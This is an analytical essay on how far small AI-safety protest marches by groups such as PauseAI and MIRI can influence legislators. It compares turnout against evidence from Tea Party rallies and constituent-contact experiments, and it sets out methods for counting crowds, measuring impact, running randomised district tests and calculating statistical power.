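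The table assumes a legal, peaceful protest with one clear demand. The participation shares use populations of 69 million for the UK and 340 million for the US. The last column gives the level of confidence in the third column's claims.

| Turnout | Participation share | The most that the evidence supports | What it doesn't support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | UK 0.00014%, US 0.00003% | A meeting with a local politician, a news story if the protest is unusual, a few new volunteers | Any effect on a vote or a law | Medium |
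| About 1,000 | UK 0.0014%, US 0.0003% | National press coverage and statements from politicians who already sympathise. If all 1,000 live in one district, perhaps a small change in how its representative votes | A national law of any kind | Medium for coverage, low for votes |
| About 10,000 | UK 0.014%, US 0.003% | More politicians willing to ask a question or sponsor a bill | A majority for a bill that the industry opposes | Low |
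| About 100,000 | UK 0.14%, US 0.03% | Help for a modest bill that already has powerful allies, such as one on audits | A pause or a treaty | Low |
| Several million (shares for 3 million) | UK 4.3%, US 0.9% | A pause high on the national agenda, a recorded vote in one chamber, some effect on the next election | A certain win, even above 3.5% of the population | Medium for the agenda, low for the rest |

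The middle rows are the least certain. The American studies of rain and temperature cover national days of protest with at least 440,000 people, while the experiments on Belgian politicians used descriptions of crowds of between ten and a little over 5,000. A single march of 10,000 or 100,000 falls between the two. The bottom row is based mainly on the nuclear freeze, whose march of a million people helped win one vote in the House of Representatives, and on No Kings, which drew about eight million people and got little response from Congress.

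### The Tea Party figure applied to Congress

The best estimate linking the number of protesters to votes in Congress comes from the Tea Party rallies. Where rain kept about 0.083% of residents away, representatives later cast roughly one fewer conservative vote in 24. The same share is about 640 people in a congressional district, which now has about 770,000 residents, and about 280,000 people across the United States.

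If all 435 House members moved by that much, 14 to 19 would switch sides on a typical vote. That would have been more than enough to pass the 1982 freeze resolution, which failed by two votes, but it would not be enough to pass a bill that only 100 members support.

The figure also describes people added to existing rallies on a national day of protest, so it may not hold for an AI group starting from nothing in a district. Using the highest crowd counts doubles the figures to about 1,300 people per district and 580,000 nationally. The effect on votes may also be a coincidence, since about one in eleven placebo dates produced an effect as large. Tea Party rallies brought conservatives to the polls, where they voted Republican, so Democrats had a reason to worry. People who want an AI pause have no party to vote for, so a crowd of the same size might not worry politicians.

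### One capital or several districts

A march of 1,000 people in Washington can include 640 constituents of at most one member of Congress, and only if most of the marchers live in that member's district. If they came evenly from ten districts, each member would have 100 constituents there, about a sixth of that number. A group with 1,000 supporters that wants to influence votes in Congress should therefore focus on one or two important members, such as the chair of a committee that handles AI bills.

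It takes fewer protesters to reach 0.083% of a district's residents when the district is small. A British constituency has about 106,000 residents, so it would take 88 people, and 1,000 protesters could reach that share in 11 constituencies. In the New York State Assembly, where each member represents about 130,000 people, it would take about 110 per district. British MPs rarely vote against their party, so the American result probably overstates what 88 people could do in a British constituency. But a supportive MP can help in other ways, such as tabling an amendment, and PauseAI UK needed only one MP for that.

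A protest in a capital is close to the national press, and ministers can see the crowd. In London, the offices of Google DeepMind and OpenAI are also within walking distance of each other. If a protest is meant to produce a news story or a statement from a company, 1,000 people in one place are better than 11 small crowds that only local papers cover.

The local strategy is hard to carry out because AI safety has many supporters in London and the San Francisco Bay Area but few in most other places. Bringing supporters in by coach doesn't solve this, because a legislator has little reason to care about visitors from another district. PauseAI UK has started groups in other cities, which is a slow way to build support but does reach legislators' own constituents. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, each group is supposed to give public talks, advertise protests and have as many members as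 possible meet their MP in person.

### How fast the marches could grow

London's AI marches grew from between 300 and 500 people in February 2026 to around 1,000 in November, if Mills's figure is right. That is an increase of two to three times in nine months. Getting from 1,000 to 100,000 means growing a hundredfold. If turnout doubles every nine months, this takes

9 × log(100) ÷ log(2) ≈ 60 months,

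or five years. If it triples every nine months, it takes about three. PauseAI UK gives a doubling time of seven months for its protests since 2023, which falls between the two.

| Turnout | Doubling every nine months | Doubling every seven months | Tripling every nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 5.0 years | 3.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 million | 7.5 years | 5.8 years | 4.7 years |

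Two marches are too few to establish a trend, and the counts are too rough to show how fast turnout grew between them. Pull the Plug brought about half of February's crowd. If only 150 people came for AI safety in February and 1,000 did in November, turnout grew almost sevenfold, and at that rate it would reach 100,000 in less than two years. If the true numbers were 500 and 700, reaching 100,000 would take more than ten years.

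The growth wasn't smooth either. Foot reported that in September, after the warnings from inside the AI companies, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Joseph Miller, its director, said growth had been steady until then, but "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". A projection based on growth from February to November assumes that a similar jump will recur every nine months.

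Miller doesn't expect steady doubling to produce a mass movement by itself. One of the two scenarios in PauseAI UK's plan begins with an AI catastrophe that falls short of extinction but alarms millions of people. The group then calls a march, a million people come to Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause. Michaël Trazzi, who held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025, questioned this scenario in a comment on *One year of PauseAI UK*. Doubling every seven months from 300 people would give a crowd of about 10,000 by early 2029, a hundredth of the million. November's turnout was ahead of that schedule, which implied 600 by October. Trazzi put the scenario's chances at about 0.5%, multiplying a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance of the catastrophe and a 10% chance that the government gives way.

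Miller replied that the last two aren't independent, since a government is much more likely to act after a catastrophe. Miller also put the chance of the catastrophe nearer 30%. If the government then gave in half the time, the result would be 7.5%. These numbers are guesses, but the disagreement matters for planning. Miller thinks a march of 1,000 people today is valuable partly because it helps to have an organisation ready when far more people want to join.

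Fridays for Future shows that a protest movement can grow much faster than any of these projections. Greta Thunberg began alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, and more than a million people worldwide joined the first global strike the following March, so participation doubled about every ten days on average. However, the strikers were spread over thousands of towns, where pupils who already saw each other every day could walk out together without travelling. Climate change had also been a familiar cause for decades. AI campaigners could still let people start protests wherever they live, since that doesn't depend on schools. Fast growth may not last, as in Berlin, where the strikes later shrank to a fraction of their peak.

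### A Washington march that depends on 100,000 pledges

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has tried to avoid years of small marches. Its leaders wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's website invites people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning artificial superintelligence. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website, explains that marches can be powerful if they are large but "can send the wrong message if they're small". MIRI aims to give at least a month's notice of the march once enough people have pledged.

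At the end of May 2026, the counter showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target. It had shown 711 in February or earlier, so pledges had grown by at most about 115 a month. At that pace, the rest would take more than 70 years. Another 1,896 people had asked only for updates. September's alarm may have sped up pledging, and MIRI had hardly advertised the march. A web page that collects pledges costs little to keep running, and in August MIRI was still asking visitors to sign, as its second suggestion after contacting their representatives.

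The page's designer, who posts as Raemon, argued for it in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*. Raemon wrote that a crowd of 100,000 would show politicians that anyone who speaks up about extinction has the support of a substantial part of the public. Raemon first argued that 10,000 people would achieve approximately nothing, then withdrew this and argued more narrowly that either march would need recruiting far beyond the existing AI safety community and favours from famous people, who won't keep saying yes. Supporters are also more willing to travel once than every few months. Raemon added that a long series of protests would probably drift into general complaints about technology that politicians could dismiss.

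One reader answered with the example of Moscow in 2011, where a first rally against election fraud drew 50,000 to 100,000 people and a second drew about twice as many, because the first had shown that it was safe to attend. Raemon pointed out that the first rally was already huge. Another reader doubted that small protests send a bad message, because nobody would have heard of Thunberg's if it had failed. That seems right for a first protest, but less so for a movement that has just drawn 1,000 people, because reporters and politicians will notice if its next march draws 300.

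It is unclear how many of the 100,000 would turn up. One reader calculated that even with 30 days' notice, a trip to Washington would be feasible on fewer than half of all dates. Signing up to a campaign is even weaker evidence that someone will march. If the "tens of thousands" of sign-ups in September meant 20,000, November's march drew at most 5% of that number, though many of the people who signed up lived far from London and had never promised to march.

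The San Francisco marches suggest that turnout can instead exceed expectations. Two days before the march on 21 March, Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 people, and nearly 200 came. Four days before the July march, Trazzi expected about 200, and the local press reported "hundreds". These were local events with fixed dates, but the Washington march could also draw more people than expected once it had a date and some publicity. If half of the pledgers came and each brought one other person, the crowd would still be 100,000. Anything from 30,000 to 150,000 seems possible.

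A march of 100,000 people drawn evenly from all 435 congressional districts would include about 230 from each. That is about a third of the Tea Party figure, but enough to fill every representative's office the following Monday.

### The same hours spent contacting legislators

Contacting legislators is the obvious alternative to marching, and its effects have been tested in randomised experiments, which are rare in protest research. MSUToday (2023) describes how Daniel Bergan, who studies communication at Michigan State University, worked with coalitions that were already asking citizens to contact their lawmakers about major bills in New Hampshire and Michigan. In each state, volunteers contacted some legislators, chosen at random, and not others, so any later difference in votes was probably due to the contact.

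*Writing Your Representatives* found that an average of three messages per legislator in New Hampshire raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) found that in Michigan, at least one phone call from a constituent raised support by 11% to 12%, regardless of the legislator's party or gender and of how competitive the district was.

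A march of 1,000 people takes 5,000 hours if each person spends five hours on it, including travel. Three 15-minute calls to each of Britain's 650 MPs would take less than 500 hours. If the calls worked as well as they did in Michigan, 78 more MPs would back an AI bill, which is more than the 63 politicians who signed PauseAI's open letter.

That is implausibly optimistic, because the experiments tested votes on bills already before a state legislature, and no bill for an AI pause is before Parliament. State legislators also hear from fewer people and face less pressure from party leaders. In New Hampshire, each member of the lower house represents only about 3,500 residents, so three messages there are equivalent, per resident, to about 660 in a congressional district.

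Messages have also become cheaper to send since the New Hampshire experiment, which Bergan published in 2009. Sending ten thousand emails now costs an interest group about as much as sending a hundred. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* describes inboxes so full of form letters that legislators and their staff have had to find new ways of reading them. Page, an economist, cites a survey in which 23% of Americans had contacted a politician in the past year. In a congressional district with 600,000 adults, that would be almost 140,000 people, though many of them will have contacted a mayor or a state legislator. An AI campaigner's email is one of many, but a phone call in the constituent's own words, or a visit, should stand out more because it takes more effort.

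More recently, in *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no effect on what legislators did. They tested whether expert information from professionals changes minds, so the result doesn't contradict Bergan's, but it casts doubt on the value of the memos and briefings that AI safety groups send to politicians. If both sets of results hold up, knowing that a voter cares may influence a legislator more than the quality of the argument does.

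### What PauseAI's lobbying has achieved

PauseAI US, which is independent of the British group, brought volunteers to Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026. The call for applications, *PauseCon US*, offered training in grassroots lobbying and meetings with participants' own congressional offices. The organisers arranged meetings, mostly with staff, for at least 60 people. The volunteers asked for a treaty to halt development of the most advanced AI, public statements about extinction risk, and support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

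The known results of the meetings are modest. Staff asked questions, volunteers collected contacts to follow up, and one meeting produced a possible lead on at least two more offices. So far, there is no evidence that the meetings led to a vote or a new sponsor. It is hard to tell whether congressional staff were interested, because they are polite to everyone. The volunteers also held a rally at the Capitol, where rallies are common, and passers-by paid it little attention.

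Smaller efforts elsewhere have produced clearer results, though only in the form of statements. PauseAI Australia credits emails from its volunteers and one question at a public meeting with persuading five politicians to sign a statement against superintelligence in December 2025. The group was small, with 70 newsletter subscribers a month later. This is the group's own account, but it is easy to believe, because signing carries little risk for a politician and the request came in front of an audience. PauseAI UK had less success when it screened a film in Parliament about California's vetoed AI bill, which two MPs and one member of the House of Lords attended.

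Professional lobbying has won more statements from politicians than protests have. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the campaign group's staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices about extinction risk, and over 110 British lawmakers had joined a coalition that calls superintelligence a threat to national security. The group also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. An AI safety supporter who wants politicians to speak out could reasonably conclude that paid staff are a better use of money than a march. PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year in total.

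In Miller's other scenario for success, constituents would show this kind of persistence. PauseAI UK would have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 for each MP, who would write to their MP, ask for meetings and all turn up. The model is the American sugar lobby. One politician recalled five weeks of calls from people in the district who made pumps or boxes for sugar producers and feared for their jobs. PauseAI UK has about 20 people who help regularly behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who reliably come to events. Counting anyone who gives five hours a month as a dedicated volunteer, Miller gave it a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society, or 50% with ten staff. Twenty constituents in an MP's office would probably do more for an AI bill than the same twenty in a London crowd, though some of them might first have joined at a march.

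### The organisers' case for small protests

Recruitment is the best argument for marching with only a few hundred people. Da Rui and Fournes, who help to lead PauseAI, argue that people worried about extinction have neglected movement-building, and that governance efforts are more likely to succeed with a movement behind them. Many of PauseAI UK's members had never campaigned for anything before, and a march gives them a way to start. The group often holds one around the same time as a conference, because people sign up more readily to hear speakers than to march.

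The Tea Party rallies produced roughly one extra local organiser for every 11 extra protesters. At that rate, November's march would produce about 90 organisers, more than four times the roughly 20 regular helpers Miller reported earlier in the year. The rate may well be lower for AI protests, because the group had only those 20 or so helpers even after February's march drew 300 people or more.

Small protests can also reach a large audience through the press. *MIT Technology Review*, *The Independent* and *The Wall Street Journal* all covered the February march. Miller thinks first-time protesters make a better story than seasoned activists. Transformer quoted Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, telling the crowd that people should listen when groups with such different concerns all want AI to slow down. But three hunger strikers received international coverage a few months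 earlier, so the size of the march may have had little to do with the attention it got.

The third aim is to influence company leaders directly. Trazzi's San Francisco marches asked the chief executives for a statement on a conditional pause, and the first march took place after Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause from its own safety policy. A few hundred people are more likely to matter here than in Congress, because they are asking one person for a short statement, and that person's employees can see the crowd from the office. Such a statement could eventually help persuade legislators too. California's disclosure law passed after Anthropic endorsed it, and politicians can vote for stricter rules more easily if the companies have already said they would accept them.

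## Which figures advocates should track

A campaign that can't expect to change a law for years needs earlier signs of whether its protests are working. Turnout is the easiest figure to publicise, but a large protest can have no lasting effect. An AI safety group with a few hundred supporters will learn more from tracking how many marchers live in the districts it wants to influence, how many are still active three months later, and how many of those districts' legislators do something about AI safety that they hadn't done before.

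Volunteers can collect these figures with clipboards and a phone camera. Showing that a protest caused a legislator to act requires an experiment, and few AI groups are large enough to run a conclusive one.

### Counting a crowd

The usual way to count a stationary crowd is to multiply its area by its density. *How many were there when it mattered?* (Watson and Yip, 2011) traces this method to 1967, when a researcher named Jacobs estimated the size of protests at Berkeley from the grid squares marked on a plaza. A loose crowd has about one person per square metre, a solid crowd two, and a very dense crowd four.

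A rough calculation can show that a claimed crowd size is implausible. In 2011 the organisers of a vigil in Hong Kong's Victoria Park claimed 150,000 people, and the police said 77,000. Watson and Yip put the density at slightly under two people per square metre, which gives about 80,000 people over the site's 42,000 square metres. The organisers' figure would have required people across the whole park to stand almost as close together as at the front of a rock concert. With decent photographs, the standard error of such an estimate is about 10%, so the true figure was probably within 16,000 of 80,000.

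Marches need a different method because they bunch up and stretch out. Organisers can film from a fixed, raised position and count the people who pass. Women's March San Diego's *Crowd Size Estimation Guidance* recommends counting one-minute samples from the beginning, middle and end of the film. An average of 100 people a minute over an hour gives 6,000. A march of 1,000 needs no sampling, because at 50 people a minute it passes the camera in 20 minutes and one volunteer can count everyone on the film.

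A single camera misses anyone who leaves before reaching it or joins further along. Watson and Yip therefore describe counting at two points, A and B, and asking a sample of people at B whether they also passed A. If q is the share who did, the total is

N = N_A + N_B × (1 − q).

Suppose volunteers at an AI march count 640 people at A and 700 at B, and 80 of the 100 people they question at B had passed A. (The numbers are invented.) The total is 640 + 700 × 0.2 = 780. If each count has a standard error of 3%, or about 19 and 21 people, the standard error of the total is

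√(19² + (0.2 × 21)² + 700² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 34.

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the group should report 780 people, give or take about 70. Most of the uncertainty comes from questioning only 100 people. At a large Hong Kong march in 2006, this method had a standard error of 2%.

Aerial photographs work well where trees and buildings don't hide people. *Estimativa de Público* (Ortellado, Moretto and Siqueira, 2024) estimated the crowd when supporters of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro rallied in São Paulo on 25 February 2024. It used 11 photographs that covered the avenue without overlapping, and software that marked the heads. The estimate was 185,000 people at three in the afternoon and 45,030 at five, so a count made only at five would have been about three quarters lower. The software's average error is 12% on aerial images with more than 500 people. For a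 crowd of 300, counting heads by hand is safer.

### When reports conflict

News reports often describe a crowd with a word instead of a number. For American protests, the Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0* convert "dozens" to 24, "hundreds" to 200 and "a few hundred" to 300. Coders record the lowest and highest estimates, ignoring forecasts of turnout, and the consortium uses the midpoint as its single estimate. In an example from the Ash Center's *The Real Numbers* (2024), reports of "thousands", "tens of thousands" and "about 30,000" give a midpoint of 16,000, halfway between 2,000 and 30,000. For London's November AI march, which Mills put at around 1,000 and Anadolu Agency at "hundreds", the same method would give 600.

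The rule is consistent, but it can hide the growth of a small movement. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported "about two dozen" protesters, which is counted as 24. If 90 people had come and the report had said "dozens", the figure would be the same. A march that grew from 250 people to 900 would still be counted as 200 if reporters wrote "hundreds" both times.

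Organisers can also raise a midpoint by exaggerating. The organisers of a pro-Palestine march in London in November 2023 claimed 800,000 people and the police said 300,000, according to Full Fact's *How accurate are crowd counts at large events?* The midpoint is 550,000, and if the organisers had claimed another 100,000, it would have risen by 50,000. The consortium limits this problem by excluding sources it doesn't find credible, such as Donald Trump on the size of his own rallies. ACLED, another project that records protests, sorts crowds into broad size bands instead.

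An AI safety group can avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing its own count with the film. For protests in the United States, it can also send the count to the consortium. The Ash Center's *Crowd Counting Consortium* page lists sign-in sheets, tallies of leaflets handed out and counts from photographs among the methods the consortium accepts.

### Nine measures, from turnout to votes

The table lists nine measures, ordered by the steps through which a protest might affect policy. The first few are quick to collect and easy to inflate. The last few matter most, but they change rarely and for many reasons besides protest. The campaign strategists in Commons Library's *Measuring Impact with 3 Social Movement Strategists* recommend tracking the strength of the organisation as well as change outside it, so the table covers both.

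| Measure | How to collect it | Evidence that ties it to policy | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | Count heads on film from a fixed camera and publish a range | Moderate. Where rain cut turnout at Tea Party rallies, legislators later cast slightly fewer conservative votes | Organisers exaggerate, and joint marches include people with other demands |
| Share of first-time participants | Ask every fifth marcher whether they have protested before, on any issue | Theory only. Newcomers should tell legislators more than regulars do | The share also rises when regulars stop coming |
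| Constituents per target district | Ask for postcodes at sign-in | Indirect. The Tea Party result implies about 640 extra protesters per congressional district for a small change in votes | Visitors can give a local address |
| People still active after three months | Compare sign-in sheets with later meetings, calls and volunteer shifts | Indirect. Larger Tea Party rallies left behind more organisers and donors | A group can count opening an email as activity |
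| News coverage | Search the same outlets for the same number of days each time, and note whether each story states the demand | Mixed. Coverage rose with the German school strikes, but interest in most American protest waves soon faded | Reprints inflate the total, and a story may be about arrests or costumes |
| Contacts with legislators | Log every call, letter and meeting by office | Strongest. Contact from constituents changed votes in two randomised experiments | Form emails take little effort, and extra calls to one office may add nothing |
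| Public statements | Search official records and legislators' social media accounts | Weak. Belgian politicians were more willing to act after seeing reports of larger protests | Statements cost little and often come from existing allies |
| Sponsors of bills | Check the legislature's website | Weak. Gun-control marches went with progress on bills, but a shooting may have caused both | Members can sponsor a bill they know will fail |
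| Recorded votes | Download the official roll calls | Votes decide policy, but the effect of protest on them is uncertain | Votes are rare, and a yes is safe if the other chamber will block the bill |

Measuring the share of newcomers requires a proper sample, because volunteers tend to approach people who look friendly. At the São Paulo rally, researchers questioned 575 people along the length of the demonstration over three and a half hours, with a margin of error of four percentage points, according to Agência Brasil's *Survey* (2024). A group that questioned every fifth person at a march of 1,000 would have a margin of about six points.

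The table omits sign-ups because opponents can fake them. Before a Trump rally in Tulsa in June 2020, K-pop fans encouraged Trump's critics to request tickets and stay home. Trump's campaign received more than a million requests, but 6,200 people came (The Brazilian Report, *Left-leaning supporters try to sink Bolsonaro rally with fake ticket reservations*, 2022).

Contacts with legislators have the best evidence behind them, but more contacts aren't always better. In the Michigan experiment, organisers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each legislator, and Bergan found that being contacted had an effect but the number of calls made no further difference. The experiment was too small to separate the three groups reliably, as *Writing Your Representatives* points out. Even so, a group with 100 callers should probably spread them over several offices. The Michigan bill was about school bullying,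 an issue with little press coverage and no clear party positions, so calls about an AI pause would probably have less effect.

### What protest researchers consider important

National opinion isn't in the table either, because a small group can't measure its own effect on it. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, which is far more than one march of 1,000 people could plausibly shift opinion. Many researchers still consider public opinion one of the most important things for a movement to change.

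For Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 120 academics rated how much six intermediate goals help a movement to influence national policy. Among 39 who added comments to their ratings, the number who called each goal "quite" or "extremely" important was:

- more supportive public opinion, 31;
- greater public awareness, 30;
- political allies, 29;
- sympathetic media coverage, 24;
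- support from celebrities or well-known experts, 16;
- backing from business, 10.

The top three are too close to rank. The ratings are informed judgement and don't prove that reaching a goal changes policy. Social Change Lab's *An expert survey on social movements and protest* started with a list of about 100 academics whose work the group rated highly or who edited leading journals. About half replied, and the group asked them to pass the survey on to two or three colleagues. People who have spent their careers studying protest may also overrate its importance.

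The experts disagreed with one another too. One wrote that public opinion has little effect on policy. James Hamilton of the University of Georgia gave all six goals the same rating to make the point that everything depends on context.

Colin Davis of the University of Bristol has said that when the public already agrees with a movement, the important task may be to draw attention to the gap between opinion and policy. This applies well to AI, because most American voters already say they are concerned about it. Campaigners may therefore gain more by making sure legislators hear from those voters than by trying to raise the percentage who are concerned.

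The experts rated the ability to mobilise and grow quickly after outside events as the most important organisational factor. This is a good reason to track how many people are still active after three months, since those people can run a much larger protest at short notice.

### Testing protests in randomly chosen districts

A group that chooses its protest districts at random is less likely to mistake existing support for an effect of its protests. Butler and Nickerson used random selection in a 2008 experiment in New Mexico, described in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

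An AI group could test its protests in a similar way:

1. List every district where the group could realistically hold a protest. State legislatures suit this better than Congress because their districts are smaller.
2. Pair districts that are alike in party, winning margin and what the legislator has already said about AI.
3. Toss a coin to choose one district in each pair for a protest.
4. Before the first protest, publish the main outcome, the date for measuring it and the method of comparison. The outcome might be whether the legislator publicly supports a named bill within 12 weeks.
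5. Hold similar protests in all the chosen districts, and do the same amount of other lobbying in both groups.
6. Ask someone who doesn't know where the protests took place to score the outcomes. Include every chosen district in the comparison, even if its protest fell through.

Pairing makes the two groups more alike than chance alone would. In *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments*, Imai, King and Nall (2009) recommend it whenever it is feasible, and found that it could help with as few as three pairs. If something disrupts the test in one district, such as the death of its legislator, advocates can drop both districts in that pair and the rest of the comparison stays balanced. Advocates who can afford to include only some of the possible districts should use the closest matches. In *Comment*, Small (2009) compares several ways to find them.

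Protests in one district may also influence legislators in another, which would make the measured difference too small. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2014) reanalysed the New Mexico experiment and reported that legislators had shared the survey results with one another, doubling the total effect. Coppock later found a coding error, and the corrected 2016 results gave too little evidence to tell whether this had happened. Spillover is a greater risk with protests because they can make the news statewide.

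October's national walkout shows that AI campaigners can organise protests in enough places for an experiment, but persuading volunteers in half of those places not to protest would be harder.

### How large an effect 40 districts can detect

An experiment with few districts can detect only very large effects. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives a formula for the smallest effect that meets both standards:

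minimum detectable effect = M × √(1 ÷ (P × (1 − P))) × σ ÷ √N.

Here N is the total number of districts, P is the share that get a protest, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. M is a multiplier that reflects the two standards. It is about 2.8 in large samples, as Jakiela, in *Power Calculations*, notes, and 2.88 with 40 districts. With 20 districts in each group, the result is

2.88 × √(1 ÷ 0.25) × σ ÷ √40 ≈ 0.91σ.

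The last column of the table converts this into a yes-or-no outcome, such as support for a bill, for cases where about half of legislators say yes.

| Districts in each group | Smallest effect the test can reliably detect | Difference in the share of legislators saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 standard deviations | 55 percentage points |
| 20 | 0.91 | 41 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 27 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 20 |
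| 200 | 0.28 | 14 |

With 20 districts in each group, protests would have to raise support from about 30% to 70% for the test to detect the effect reliably. The phone calls in Michigan raised support by only 11 or 12 percentage points.

Matching districts well lets a study detect smaller effects. If the outcomes in paired districts have a correlation of 0.5, 20 pairs can detect an effect of about 0.66 standard deviations, compared with about 0.9 if the outcomes are uncorrelated. If the group holds only ten of its 20 planned protests, the smallest detectable effect in the uncorrelated case doubles to 1.8.

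A small campaign that runs this test will therefore probably find no statistically significant effect, even if its protests work. If the true effect is 0.25 standard deviations, the chance of detecting it with 20 districts in each group is about 12%. A significant result would overstate the effect, because an estimate has to reach 0.64 to count as significant, more than twice the true value. The campaign shouldn't give up protesting because of a disappointing result, or advertise an encouraging one as proof.

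Several advocacy groups could follow the same plan and combine their results. Five tests in different districts, with 20 in each group per test, would together detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations.

A single group can learn more by randomising people instead of districts. Suppose 400 newcomers sign in at its marches. The group phones 200 of them, chosen at random, in the following week and sends the others only its usual emails. If 20% of those who got only emails are still active after three months, the test can reliably detect a rise to about 32% among those who got a call. The group would learn whether phone calls keep more newcomers active, though not whether marches change policy.

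### When to expand, change or stop

Organisers who have spent months on protests can always find a reason to hold one more, but this is harder if they wrote down rules before the first. The rules below are for a local group that plans three protests aimed at five legislators and reviews the results three months after the last one. A "new step" means a public statement, bill sponsorship or vote that the legislator had not previously offered. The thresholds are judgements, and a group can adjust them, but only before it starts.

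- Expand to more districts if at least one newcomer in ten is still active and at least two of the five legislators have taken a new step. One in ten is close to the Tea Party figure of one extra organiser for every 11 extra protesters.
- Change the follow-up if fewer than one newcomer in ten is still active. Change where the group recruits if most marchers live outside the five districts. Change the form of the protest if most news stories leave out the demand.
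- Stop the series if no legislator has taken a new step and fewer than one newcomer in 20 is still active. Spend the hours on calls and visits to legislators instead.
- Stop at once if protesters turn violent, or if a supportive legislator withdraws because of the protests.

Changes in turnout alone shouldn't trigger any of these decisions. Two counts that each have a standard error of 34 can easily differ by 90 people through counting error, so a fall from 780 to 700 may not be real. A sudden rise may be due more to the news than to the organisers, as in September 2026.

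A group that runs a district experiment should also avoid checking the results after every round and stopping as soon as they look statistically significant. If it tests five times at the 5% level, its chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist rises from 5% to about 14%.

A group considering disruptive tactics, such as blocking roads, should first find out whether local voters support an AI pause. In the Apollo Academic Surveys results, 69% of the experts thought disruptive tactics were effective for causes with high public awareness and support, but only 30% thought so for causes with high awareness and low support.
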